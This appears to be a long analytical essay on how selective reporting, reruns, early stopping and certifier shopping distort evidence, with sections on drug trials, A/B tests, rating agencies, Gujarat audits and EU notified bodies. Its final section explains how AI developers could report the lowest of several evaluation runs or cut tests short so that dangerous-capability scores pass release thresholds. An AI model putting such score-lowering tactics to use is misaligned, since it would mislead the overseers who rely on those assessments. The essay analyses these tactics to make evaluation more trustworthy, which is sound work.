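A spike is a surplus of results that only just pass. An applicant that keeps adding to the same data creates a spike because it stops as soon as the result passes. A step is a drop in the number of results on the failing side, without a surplus of narrow passes. Hidden reruns usually leave a step because each rerun is a fresh test, as likely as the first to pass by a wide margin. Selective reporting also leaves a step, so it is hard to tell apart from hidden reruns using the results alone.

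Selective continuation can produce results that look suspicious even without a break at the threshold. In the running example, 38% of products pass a first test. If only those products go on to a second test, 58% of them pass it, because most of them are good. The pass rate rises by 20 percentage points even though nobody has hidden or repeated a test.

### The shape of honest p-values

To recognise an excess of results just past a threshold, researchers need to know what results would look like without manipulation. In *Detecting p-hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2019) work this out for the *p-curve*, the distribution of p-values across many studies.

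Suppose each study tests whether a drug is better than nothing. Let *h* be the drug's true effect, measured in standard errors, and let *c* be the estimated effect, in the same units, that gives a p-value of *p*. For a one-sided test, the height of the curve at *p* is

e^(*hc* − *h*²/2)

The height of the p-value curve at any point is the likelihood ratio of a result with that p-value, comparing a drug with effect *h* to a worthless one. For a worthless drug, *h* is zero and the height is 1 everywhere, so all p-values are equally likely. For an effective drug, smaller p-values are stronger evidence of an effect, so the curve falls steadily as *p* rises. A mixture of flat and falling curves cannot rise or jump. Elliott and colleagues prove that this holds for many common tests, whatever the mix of true effects.

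A fair comparison allows for somewhat more results just on the passing side of the threshold than just on the other. If a drug has an 80% chance of success in a trial with a two-sided threshold of 0.05, about 2.7% of its trials will give a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05, and 2.1% will give one between 0.05 and 0.06.

The simplest check is the *caliper test*, which counts the results in a narrow band on each side of the threshold. A narrow band contains few results. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) finds at most weak evidence of bunching, but at the standard width its test compared only three estimates.

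Elliott and colleagues also find limits on the height of the curve. Whatever the drug's true effect, the height at *c* cannot exceed e^(*c*²/2), which is 6.8 at the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. A result exactly at that threshold therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 6.8. If 30% of drugs are effective and the rest are worthless, no more than 75% of the drugs that stop exactly there are effective, even when companies disclose everything. If companies instead ran one fixed-size trial per drug, with an 80% chance of success for an effective drug and 2.5% for a worthless one, 93% of the drugs that passed would be effective, and most of them would pass by a comfortable margin.

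Anscombe's view is consistent with results clustering just past a threshold. An approver that calculates the posterior for each drug will see that narrow passes are weak evidence, without needing to know why there are so many. But an approver will be too confident in these passes if it treats all significant results alike, whether or not the applicants were honest.

### Manipulation that leaves no trace

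Looking for a jump can miss a great deal of manipulation. If a company tests a worthless drug ten times and reports only the smallest p-value, it has a 40% chance of a result below 0.05, but the p-curve for such companies still falls smoothly. The upper limit on the curve's height can detect some of these cases. Here, the curve's height at a one-sided p-value of 0.05 is 6.3, which exceeds the limit of 3.9.

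*When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2025) shows that some selection cannot be detected from the reported results, however many there are. Suppose true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one standard error, and each researcher runs two independent tests and reports the larger estimate. That estimate is the true effect plus the larger of two random errors. A literature without this selection could have exactly the same distribution of estimates if its true effects were 0.56 standard errors larger on average, so no analysis of the distribution can tell the two apart.

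A researcher who tries again only after a failure leaves a jump in the number of results at the significance threshold. In Faridani's version, the researcher reports the first result if it is significant and otherwise reports the better of two. The jump can be smallest for worthless drugs, which an approver most wants to catch. If a worthless drug has a 2.5% chance of success in each test, the second attempt raises the chance of a false positive to 4.9%. But there are only about 1% more results just above the threshold than just below it, because most second attempts also fail and choosing the better of two failures adds near misses. For an effective drug with an 80% chance of success in each test, there are three times as many results just above the threshold as just below it.

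Rare manipulation is also hard to find. Faridani shows that when true effects vary, a small amount of selection closely resembles a small change in those effects. Halving the share of manipulated results at least quadruples the number of results a test needs to detect the manipulation. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence of honesty, particularly in a small sample.

### Published research

Many studies of bunching use data that Abel Brodeur and colleagues collected from economics journals. One of their datasets contains 50,078 tests from 641 papers in three leading journals between 2005 and 2011. Elliott and colleagues ran six tests on the p-curve from the original data, and four showed an irregularity. But in 427 of the results, the estimate is exactly twice its standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.046.

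Rounding could explain much of this. An estimate printed as 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 appears to be exactly two standard errors from zero, but the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 5. When Elliott and colleagues used a version of the data that spreads rounded values over the range they might have come from, none of the six tests found an irregularity in the full sample. With one randomly chosen result per paper, only the test that also uses the upper limits found one.

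Faridani developed a test that measures the distance between the reported results and the nearest distribution that honest reporting could produce. He applied it to 19,155 results from a later dataset by Brodeur and colleagues, and found distortions that rounding could not explain in all four research designs he examined, including randomised trials. This is better evidence of selection in economics than a cluster of results at exactly two standard errors. It does not show whether authors or journals did the selecting, or how much the selection exaggerated the effects.

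The evidence from medicine is mixed. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) used software to collect p-values from the text of papers in many fields. They concluded that p-hacking was widespread but that its effect was probably small compared with the real effects under study. Elliott and colleagues reanalysed more than 350,000 of these p-values from medicine and health. After correcting for rounding, they still found an irregularity with two of their five tests, but with none when they used one p-value per paper.

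Faridani examined 17,680 results from 5,310 large medical trials and detected no selection with any test. The trials came from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, whose reviewers search widely for the trials on each question. They are closer to an approver's evidence than a collection of all p-values in medical papers would be, but a drug regulator would also want to know what companies report when approval is at stake.

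### Drug trials by phase and sponsor

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, examined that question with results from ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry of trials. They collected p-values for the trials' main outcomes: 3,953 from phase II trials, which usually involve few patients, and 3,664 from the larger phase III trials on which the FDA mainly relies.

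Adda and colleagues found no spike in results just past the 5% threshold. In phase III trials by smaller companies, however, they found a step, meaning that results were more common everywhere above the threshold than the numbers just below it would suggest. They interpret this as a sign that some companies concealed failures. The ten largest companies had no statistically significant step, and secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, had no meaningful step for any group. They suggest that smaller companies may have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose.

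The lack of a spike suggests that companies seldom extend a phase III trial until its result just passes the threshold. It is weaker evidence about early stopping, because a company with planned looks at the data stops at a different threshold. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule with five looks, a trial that stops early has a result beyond 4.56, 3.23, 2.63 or 2.28 standard errors, depending on the look, so a search for bunching at 1.96 would miss it.

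Adda and colleagues also found that about 35% of results were significant in both phase II and phase III for trials run by universities, government agencies and other sponsors outside the industry. For trials run by companies, the share rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III.

To find out how much of this rise came from companies dropping weak drugs, the researchers matched phase II trials to later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the probability of continuing depended on the phase II result, and gave more weight to phase II results that were more likely to lead to a further trial. The reweighted results show what phase III results would look like if the choice of which drugs to continue were the only cause of the rise.

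| Sponsors | Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | Part that selective continuation does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 24.9 points | about 12 points |
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 points | 3.4 points, not statistically significant |

Selective continuation explains just over half of the rise for the industry as a whole and most of it for the largest companies. It explains less of the 25.8-point rise for smaller companies, part of which remained unexplained, because smaller companies were more likely than large ones to continue after a weak phase II result.

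The calculation assumes that a drug's expected phase III result equals the phase II result of a similar trial, which ignores luck in phase II. Under the same assumption, every product in the running example that passed the first test would also pass the second, but only 58% do. The method may therefore attribute too much of the rise to selective continuation. But phase III trials are usually larger, and a trial with four times as many patients doubles the expected result, measured in standard errors. Adda and colleagues control for the number of patients when they estimate which drugs continue, but larger trials could still account for some of the unexplained rise. The 12 points are therefore an uncertain estimate of how much companies hid or manipulated.

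These results support part of Henry and Ottaviani's account. Companies do continue or give up in response to results, but the clearest evidence comes from their decisions between trials about whether to pay for the next phase. The step at the threshold among smaller companies matters more for an approver that relies on a fixed error rate. If those companies leave out failed trials, the false approval rate is higher than the approver intended, and a company may expect to gain from testing a worthless drug.

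### Online experiments

To see how close an experiment was to the threshold the day before it stopped, researchers need daily records, not just the final results. In *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2018), Berman, Pekelis and colleagues used daily records of 2,101 experiments from Optimizely, a company that provides software for testing changes to web pages. Optimizely's customers started the experiments in April 2014 and could watch the results as they came in and stop at any time.

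The software displayed a confidence level, which was one minus the one-sided p-value. Berman and colleagues compared experiments just below and just above a round confidence level to see if crossing it made the customer more likely to stop. Where their more flexible model found a jump at 90% confidence, the odds of stopping that day were five to eight times as high above the level as below it. They estimated that 57% of customers whose experiments came close to this level responded to it. Such stopping raised the share of false discoveries among these customers' significant results from 33% to 42%.

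A revised version from later that year, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, put the share of customers at 73% and the increase in the false discovery rate at seven percentage points, from 33% to 40%. Both versions use the same 2,101 experiments, so the difference shows how much the estimates depend on the method. In the first version, the jump at 90% was statistically significant in fewer than half of the comparisons, and its significance depended on the width of the band used around the threshold. The jump was also clearer at 90% than at 95%, the software's default threshold for declaring a winner.

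The rise in false discoveries is less certain than the optional stopping. Berman and colleagues estimated false discoveries by multiplying the number of ineffective changes by the nominal error rate, although optional stopping makes the true rate higher. But we should expect some rise even with full disclosure. A result at exactly 90% confidence has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.3 in favor of a real effect. If three quarters of changes do nothing, as the revised version estimates, at least 57% of the changes whose tests stop at exactly 90% confidence are ineffective.

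By contrast, *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* (Miller and Hosanagar, 2025) found essentially no evidence of bunching at any of several thresholds in the final p-values of 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on another platform. The same was true in an extended sample of more than 16,000 p-values. Simulations in the paper indicate that the analysis would have detected even a modest amount of p-hacking.

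The software did not discourage firms from stopping an experiment once it reached 95% confidence. *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that results then moved from a "pending" section of the screen to an "actionable" one. Yet the median p-value at the end of an experiment was 0.41, so firms stopped many experiments far from significance.

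The two studies may both be right, since they looked at different customers and used different methods. Berman and colleagues found more p-hacking among media companies and less among technology companies, while Miller and Hosanagar studied online shops. A shop that adopts a useless change mainly harms itself, so it has less reason to deceive anyone than an applicant seeking approval does. Miller and Hosanagar also suggest that firms learn from experience and from the money at stake.

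A customer who checks once a day will usually stop somewhat past the threshold. The median test in Berman and colleagues' sample ran for about 20 days. At that point, another day of data typically moves the result by 0.2 standard errors, enough to take it from 90% confidence to 93%. Final results would then be spread over a range instead of forming a sharp spike. This makes optional stopping harder to find in final p-values, though a well-designed test would still detect a large effect.

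Optional stopping also contributes less to false positives than the quality of the products does. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimates, from 2,766 experiments, that 18% to 25% of results significant at the 5% level are false. It attributes this mostly to the roughly 70% of changes that had no effect. An approver that prevented all p-hacking would still face many false positives if most of its applicants had ineffective products.

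Optimizely responded in 2015 by changing its statistics to allow for repeated looks, so customers could still stop when they liked. This is the fifth view's approach. Results might still cluster just past the new threshold, but the error guarantee would hold.

### Records that separate the causes

An approver that finds a cluster should first ask for dated results from every look at the data. If an applicant stopped openly at the threshold, these will show the evidence rising to that level in one continuous series. They will also show whether the applicant ignored an earlier failure or started a new series after it. Final results alone can't show this. Berman and colleagues' daily records show how much more an approver can learn from the history.

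To check for selective continuation, the approver needs results from both phases, including those for products that applicants dropped. Checking for hidden reruns and selective reporting requires an independent list of tests.

If there is no such list, the approver can retest a sample of approved products itself, as researchers have done in studies of pollution audits. In the running example, 58% of approved products would pass a fresh test if applicants had disclosed everything. If they had hidden up to four failures each, only 43% would pass. Retesting 100 products would usually be enough to tell these rates apart. A low pass rate could also mean that the approver had overestimated the share of good products among its applicants, but in either case it would know it was approving too many bad products.

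## Whether a refusal ends the matter

After a refusal, an applicant can apply again or take its product to another approver. Approvers sometimes misjudge products, so each new application gives a bad product another chance of approval, even if every test result is in the file.

### A certifier's judgement as a noisy test

Suppose each certifier accepts 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones. After each refusal, the applicant goes to a new certifier that doesn't know about the earlier refusals. A bad product then has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of at least one acceptance in three tries, and a 41% chance in five. The table applies this to the 100 products of the running example, with the usual gain of 2 for each good product and loss of 3 for each bad one.

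| Certifiers an applicant can try | Good products accepted | Bad products accepted | Share of acceptances that are good | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 79% | 33 |
| 2 | 29.7 | 13.3 | 69% | 20 |
| 3 | 30.0 | 19.0 | 61% | 3 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 28.7 | 51% | −26 |

These figures hold only if certifiers make independent mistakes, but certifiers that read the same file will often make the same ones. Suppose one bad product in 20 is so convincing that every certifier accepts it, and independent mistakes on the rest bring each certifier's error rate to 10%. A bad product then has a 19% chance of being accepted within three tries and a 28% chance within five. If certifiers always agreed, a second application would never change the result, even for a good product that the first certifier had wrongly refused.

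Disclosing refusals helps more. An acceptance by one of these certifiers has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a refusal 1/9, so a product with one of each is back to a 30% chance of being good. Suppose the certifiers know each other's verdicts and approve a product only once acceptances outnumber refusals. With at most three tries, 98.1% of good products and 10.9% of bad ones are approved, for a gain of 36, slightly better than with a single application. The approver therefore doesn't need to ban second attempts if it counts the first refusal. But the second certifier must form its own opinion before taking that refusal into account, or it adds no information.

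### Going back to the same approver

When the FDA decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter. According to the FDA's online database *Complete Response Letters*, the letter describes the deficiencies that reviewers found and may recommend what the company should do to get approval. The company can then resubmit the application.

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) followed 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012.

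| Review cycle | Drugs approved | Total approved so far | Share of the 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 151 | 151 | 50% |
| Second | 55 | 206 | 68% |
| Third | 13 | 219 | 73% |
| Later | 3 | 222 | 74% |

Companies resubmitted 87 of the 151 refused drugs by mid-2013, and 71 of them won approval, a median of 435 days after the first refusal.

The second review approved 63% of the resubmitted drugs, a higher share than the first review approved. Repeated noisy judgements alone would produce the opposite pattern, because refused products are worse on average. In the certifier example, 34% of products pass the first time, but only 14% of the refused ones would pass a second time. The companies must therefore have chosen their more promising drugs to resubmit, fixed what was wrong, or both.

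The reasons for refusal also suggest that many companies fixed real problems. By the end of the study, the FDA had approved 31% of the drugs it had first refused only because of doubts about whether they worked, compared with 62% of those it had refused only over safety. The figures in Sacks and colleagues imply that it approved 19 of the 23 drugs whose only serious problems were in manufacturing or labelling. It approved none of the 11 drugs on which more patients had died than on the comparison treatment. Some of the drugs still unapproved when the study ended may have won approval later.

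How much an old refusal should count depends on what the company has changed. If it has repaired a manufacturing fault, the product is in effect a new one, and the refusal is little evidence about it. If it has run another trial, perhaps with a better dose, the approver should add the results to the earlier ones. In the running example, a product that has failed one test still needs two passes.

If the company resubmits the same evidence with a new argument, the likelihood ratio of a single fail is still 1/4, however often it applies, and only the reviewers' opinion can change. An approver can guard against this by asking the company to identify the mistake in the first review. The approver should be especially careful when the argument relies on part of the data, because the company may have chosen that part after seeing the results. Sacks and colleagues describe drugs that seemed to work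 only at some trial sites, or only in groups of patients that the original plan had not singled out.

Until 2025, outsiders could seldom read the FDA's refusal letters for drugs it never approved. In July of that year the FDA published more than 200 letters, but Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, point out that most were already public and that all concerned products it had later approved. Those letters alone would suggest that every refused product is eventually approved. In September the FDA added 89 previously unpublished letters for pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly, which Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, call a significant change of policy.

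Now that the FDA publishes its letters, foreign regulators, insurers and investors can check a company's account of why the FDA turned it down. Publication does little to help the FDA judge a resubmission, because it already had the letters. The FDA's stated reasons for publishing include allowing such checks and helping other developers avoid the same mistakes. It still removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and it says only that it *may* publish older letters from its archives.

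### Choosing a certifier

An applicant that can choose its certifier doesn't always want the most lenient one. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006), the owner of a product picks a certifier, which gives its opinion and may ask for changes to the price or design. Users then decide whether to adopt the product. Certifiers differ in how much they favour the owner over the users. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users.

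Suppose users adopt a product only if it has at least a 60% chance of being good. A tough certifier accepts 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones, and a soft one accepts 90% and 40%. If 30% of products are good, the tough certifier's endorsement raises the chance that a product is good to 63%, but the soft certifier's raises it to only 49%, so the applicant has to choose the tough one. If half of all products are good, the soft certifier's endorsement raises the chance to 69%, which is enough, and the applicant has a 65% chance of being endorsed instead of 50%. This matches Lerner and Tirole's result that more attractive products get softer certifiers.

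Lerner and Tirole also find that regulating the choice of certifier can't help with mildly attractive products, and that partial regulation does harm with attractive ones. These findings depend on users knowing how lenient each certifier is and trusting it accordingly. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *Certifying New Technologies*, similarly conclude that a standard-setting organisation is an effective certifier only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. But if the law gives every certifier's approval the same force, the applicant loses nothing by choosing the most lenient one.

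The applicant may also be able to adjust its price after the verdict. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*, by Gill and Sgroi, models an applicant that knows its own quality, takes a public test and then sets its price. The applicant always chooses either the toughest or the softest test available, because it can raise its price to profit more from passing a tough test or lower it to reduce the harm from failing a soft one.

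### Why hidden refusals can leave buyers better informed

*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) studies sellers that try one certifier after another. A top-tier certifier accepts only high-quality products, and a second-tier one also accepts low-quality products that are still worth buying. Neither makes mistakes, so a second try at the same tier would be useless. The seller doesn't know its product's quality at first.

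Suppose 30% of products are high quality and worth 1 to buyers, and the rest are worth 0.5. If every seller goes straight to the second tier, buyers can't tell the products apart and pay 0.65. When certifiers keep refusals secret, a single seller can do better by trying the top tier first. It gets 1 if it succeeds, and if it fails it can still sell for 0.65 in the next period. If waiting reduces the value of a sale by 10%, the seller expects to earn 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.71.

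Every seller has the same reason to try the top tier first. Once they all do, buyers realise that second-tier products have failed at the top tier, and pay only 0.5 for them. Sellers now expect 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.615, down from 0.65. But no seller can gain by going straight to the second tier, because buyers would assume that its product had also failed at the top tier.

If certifiers must disclose refusals, buyers can tell a seller that failed at the top tier from one that never tried. Sellers then do better by going straight to the second tier, which puts them back at 0.65. However, buyers know less, because a second-tier certificate covers both qualities. Farhi and colleagues conclude more generally that mandatory disclosure helps sellers as a group but has an ambiguous effect on buyers.

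In the example with noisy certifiers, disclosing refusals helped because it prevented applicants from trying repeatedly until they got a lucky acceptance. Here certifiers don't make mistakes, so disclosure only changes where sellers apply. An approver therefore has to consider both that a disclosed refusal gives the next certifier more information and that the prospect of disclosure can lead applicants to choose an easy certifier from the start.

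### Credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds and other securities usually pay the agencies that rate them. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that this can mislead investors even when every agency is honest. In their model, each agency gives an unbiased estimate, the issuer publishes only the ones it likes, and investors take these at face value.

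If two agencies' errors are independent and typically about one grade, the higher of their two ratings is 0.56 grades too high on average. If the errors are typically three grades, it is 1.7 grades too high. Issuers therefore gain little by shopping for ratings on simple assets, where agencies nearly agree, but a lot on complex ones. Investors could correct for this if they knew how many ratings an issuer had obtained.

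In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro model rating agencies that can inflate their ratings. An agency earns its fee only if the issuer likes the rating enough to buy it, but it loses future business if investors catch it overrating an asset. Suppose that future business is worth ten times the fee. If a bad asset has a 20% chance of failing in a way that exposes the agency, inflating the rating costs the agency twice the fee on average, so it stays honest. In a boom, that chance might drop to 5%, which reduces the expected cost to half the fee, and the agency inflates. More competition can make this worse, because each agency has less future business to lose and issuers have more ratings to choose from.

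An agency's incentive to flatter issuers and an issuer's ability to hide poor ratings need different remedies. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. An agency that is paid whatever it concludes has less reason to flatter the issuer, though it may still want to be hired again. But upfront payment doesn't stop issuers from selecting among ratings if they can keep poor ones private. Farhi and colleagues describe issuers that paid a "break-up fee" to stop an agency from publishing a rating they disliked, and others that paid for advice on the likely rating before deciding whether to ask for one.

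### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and her co-authors tested what happens when applicants can no longer choose their certifier. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could cause heavy pollution had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The formal safeguards were strict. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke auditors' licences for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

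The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

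The engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The table compares readings for particulates, a common air pollutant, and shows the share that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Engineers' readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment and central payment | 39% | 14% |

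Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting the particulate limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The engineers' readings rule out an explanation that bunching alone would have left open, that the auditors were honest and plants were cutting their emissions just enough to comply.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. About 44% of the engineers' readings were over the limit, so the auditors must have passed at least 65% of the violations. Under the new system, the gap fell to about 5 points, or roughly 14% of the violations by the same calculation. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

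Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution when the plant had not chosen it. So the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system. This suggests a more serious problem than in the certifier example, where each certifier had a fixed 10% error rate. A plant in Gujarat did not need to try five auditors, because competition to be hired had already made auditors lenient.

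The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, since the treated plants got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if nobody checked the readings, plants could offset the auditors' higher pay with bribes, and checks would have less effect if a reputation for leniency still brought auditors customers. They also found evidence, though not from the randomized comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped. Most of the plants were textile factories in two regions of one state, so the size of the effect may not carry over to drug trials or other kinds of certification.

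### European notified bodies

In the European Union, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices need a certificate from a *notified body*, usually a private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body. A certificate from any notified body gives access to the whole EU market, so one from a lenient body has the same legal effect as one from a strict body.

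The 1993 directive that used to govern most devices already required manufacturers to declare that they had not applied to another notified body for the same quality system. In 2012, however, the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* reported that undercover journalists had invented a hip implant with dangerous design flaws, approached several notified bodies and found one willing to approve it. The investigation showed that manufacturers could still shop among notified bodies, but not how often they did.

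Under Article 53 of the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, a manufacturer may choose any notified body designated for its type of device but may not apply to two in parallel for the same assessment. When it applies, it must disclose any earlier refusal by another body and any application it withdrew before another body reached a decision. A notified body must also tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws before a decision. Without the rules on withdrawal, a manufacturer that expected a refusal could keep it off its record by withdrawing first.

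The EU's 2024 AI Act also uses notified bodies, but mainly for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Developers of most other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses assess their own products. Under Annex VII, a developer that applies to a notified body must declare in writing that it has not filed the same application with any other.

This declaration is closer to the 1993 directive than to Article 53. Read literally, it would stop a developer from taking an identical application elsewhere after a refusal. But it doesn't require a developer with a revised application to describe the earlier one, and it doesn't mention withdrawals. Article 45 of the Act partly makes up for this by requiring notified bodies to tell each other about certificates they have refused. An application withdrawn before a decision could still go unreported. Amendments that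 took effect in July 2026 also postponed until 2 December 2027 the duty to have these biometric systems assessed (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

Both laws do more to prevent repeated applications than to prevent manufacturers from choosing a lenient body first. Suppose one notified body accepts 30% of bad products while the others accept 10%. A manufacturer with a bad product is more likely to get it accepted by going first to the lenient body than by secretly trying three of the others, and it has no refusal to declare. To prevent this, authorities would have to assign the notified body, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or check the bodies' decisions often enough to find the lenient ones.

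## How developers choose runs and checkpoints in AI capability assessments

An AI developer has less need than a device manufacturer to seek a lenient certifier, because it usually runs its own capability assessments. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. A developer can rerun, shorten or select its tests much as a drug company can, but its position differs in two ways.

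One difference from drug trials is that the developer usually wants a low score. A drug company has to show that its drug works, so careless measurement or too few patients tend to hurt its case. In a capability assessment, weak prompts, broken tools and short time limits all lower the score, which helps the developer. An outsider who sees a low score may be unable to tell whether the developer manipulated the test, ran it badly or built a safe model.

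Release is also often the default. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google deems a model acceptable to release if its assessment finds that the model has reached none of the capability levels the company tracks. An AI developer that looks only briefly for a dangerous capability and doesn't find it can release the model, whereas a drug company that runs no trial gets no approval.

Developers have also released models before outsiders could see a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, which critics said broke the company's public commitments. Google later published a model card. OpenAI said it would not issue a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was not at the frontier, according to Fortune. The companies may still have tested these models, but they were able to release them without publishing the results.

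### Reporting the lowest of several runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose an assessment has 40 tasks, and a developer may release its model without extra safeguards if the model scores 15% or less, which means solving at most six tasks. A dangerous model that solves each task with probability 0.25 will solve ten on average, but it will still score 15% or less in 9.6% of runs. If the developer runs the assessment *n* times and reports the lowest score, the chance of a passing score is

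1 − (1 − 0.096)ⁿ

which is 40% for five runs and 64% for ten.

Suppose a safe model solves each task with probability 0.1. With the safe model as the good product, the table gives the likelihood ratio of a passing score when the developer reports only the lowest-scoring run.

| Runs | Safe model passes | Dangerous model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.6% | 9.4 |
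| 3 | 99.9% | 26% | 3.8 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 64% | 1.6 |

The approver in the running example needs a likelihood ratio of at least 3.5. A pass on the lowest of three runs just meets this threshold, but a pass on the lowest of four has a ratio of only 3.0. The extra runs are not harmful in themselves. If the developer reported the average of five runs instead of the lowest, the dangerous model would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

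How much a developer gains from rerunning also depends on how consistently the model solves each task. If the model always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the other 30, its average score is still 25%, but it scores exactly 25% every time, so reruns gain nothing. In a mixed case, the model might always solve five of the tasks and solve each of the other 35 with probability 1/7. The average is again 25%, but a single run passes only 3% of the time, while the lowest-scoring of ten runs passes 27% of the time. An approver can't tell these cases apart from the overall score and would need the results for each task.

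Replacing the tasks between runs can make the result depend on luck again. If the model can reliably solve a quarter of a large pool of tasks, and the developer draws 40 at random for each run, some draws will contain few tasks that the model can solve. The chance of a score low enough to pass then returns to 9.6% per run.

Developers also have honest reasons to repeat or rescore a test. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and later that month revised the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. It also improved the grading for a test of the model's ability to find software flaws, after finding that the public grading program could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw.

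Even a routine update to a test can change scores noticeably. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology test to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking. The change did not affect Anthropic's conclusion, because human experts average 0.221 on the test and both models scored far above that. For a model close to a threshold, a shift of 0.03 or 0.04 could decide the result.

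Repairs can bias the results even if each one is justified. A developer that gets an unexpectedly high score on a dangerous-capability test has a reason to look for a fault. If it searches less carefully after a low score, it will correct faults that raised its scores and miss faults that lowered them.

### Ending a test before the model succeeds

Suppose a model solves a certain task in 5% of attempts. A developer that makes one attempt will usually record a failure, but one that makes 50 will record at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. On 40 tasks of this kind, the model would score about 5% with one attempt per task, 40% with ten and 92% with 50. All of these scores are accurate, but each measures the chance of solving a task within a different number of attempts.

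Whether the 92% or the 5% figure matters more depends on how the model might do harm. The 92% figure is a better guide when someone uses the model to attack a copy of a program on their own computer, because they can try again after each failure and can tell at once when an attempt has worked. If each failed attempt uses up months of laboratory work or alerts the authorities, the 5% figure is closer to the risk.

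A Bayesian approver would learn little from a single failed attempt. If a dangerous model solves the task 5% of the time and a safe one never does, one failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, in favor of safety. That raises a 30% prior that the model is safe to only 31%. The approver in the running example would want 25 failures in a row before approving. Under a rule that allows release unless the test finds something, one failure is enough, and the developer has no reason to make a second attempt.

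The tests on GPT-6 Astra show how much the time limit can matter. OpenAI asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, with experts supervising but giving no advice. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra would have failed a test with a one-day limit. In a similar test on an operating system's core, it succeeded within 12 hours.

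The number of attempts also affects the result. The security company Irregular gave Astra ten long attack scenarios, and Astra solved nine of them at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved six at least once, but its average success rate was 27%. With one attempt at each scenario, Sol would have solved about three on average.

On some of its own tests, OpenAI gave the model credit for repeated attempts. On a benchmark where models try to turn known browser flaws into attacks, it combined what the model achieved over five attempts. On another, where models work out what a program does without its source code, it reported results for a single attempt and for the best of four. A developer that only wanted low scores would not choose this scoring. OpenAI also describes its capability results as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training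 or longer runs might bring out more capability.

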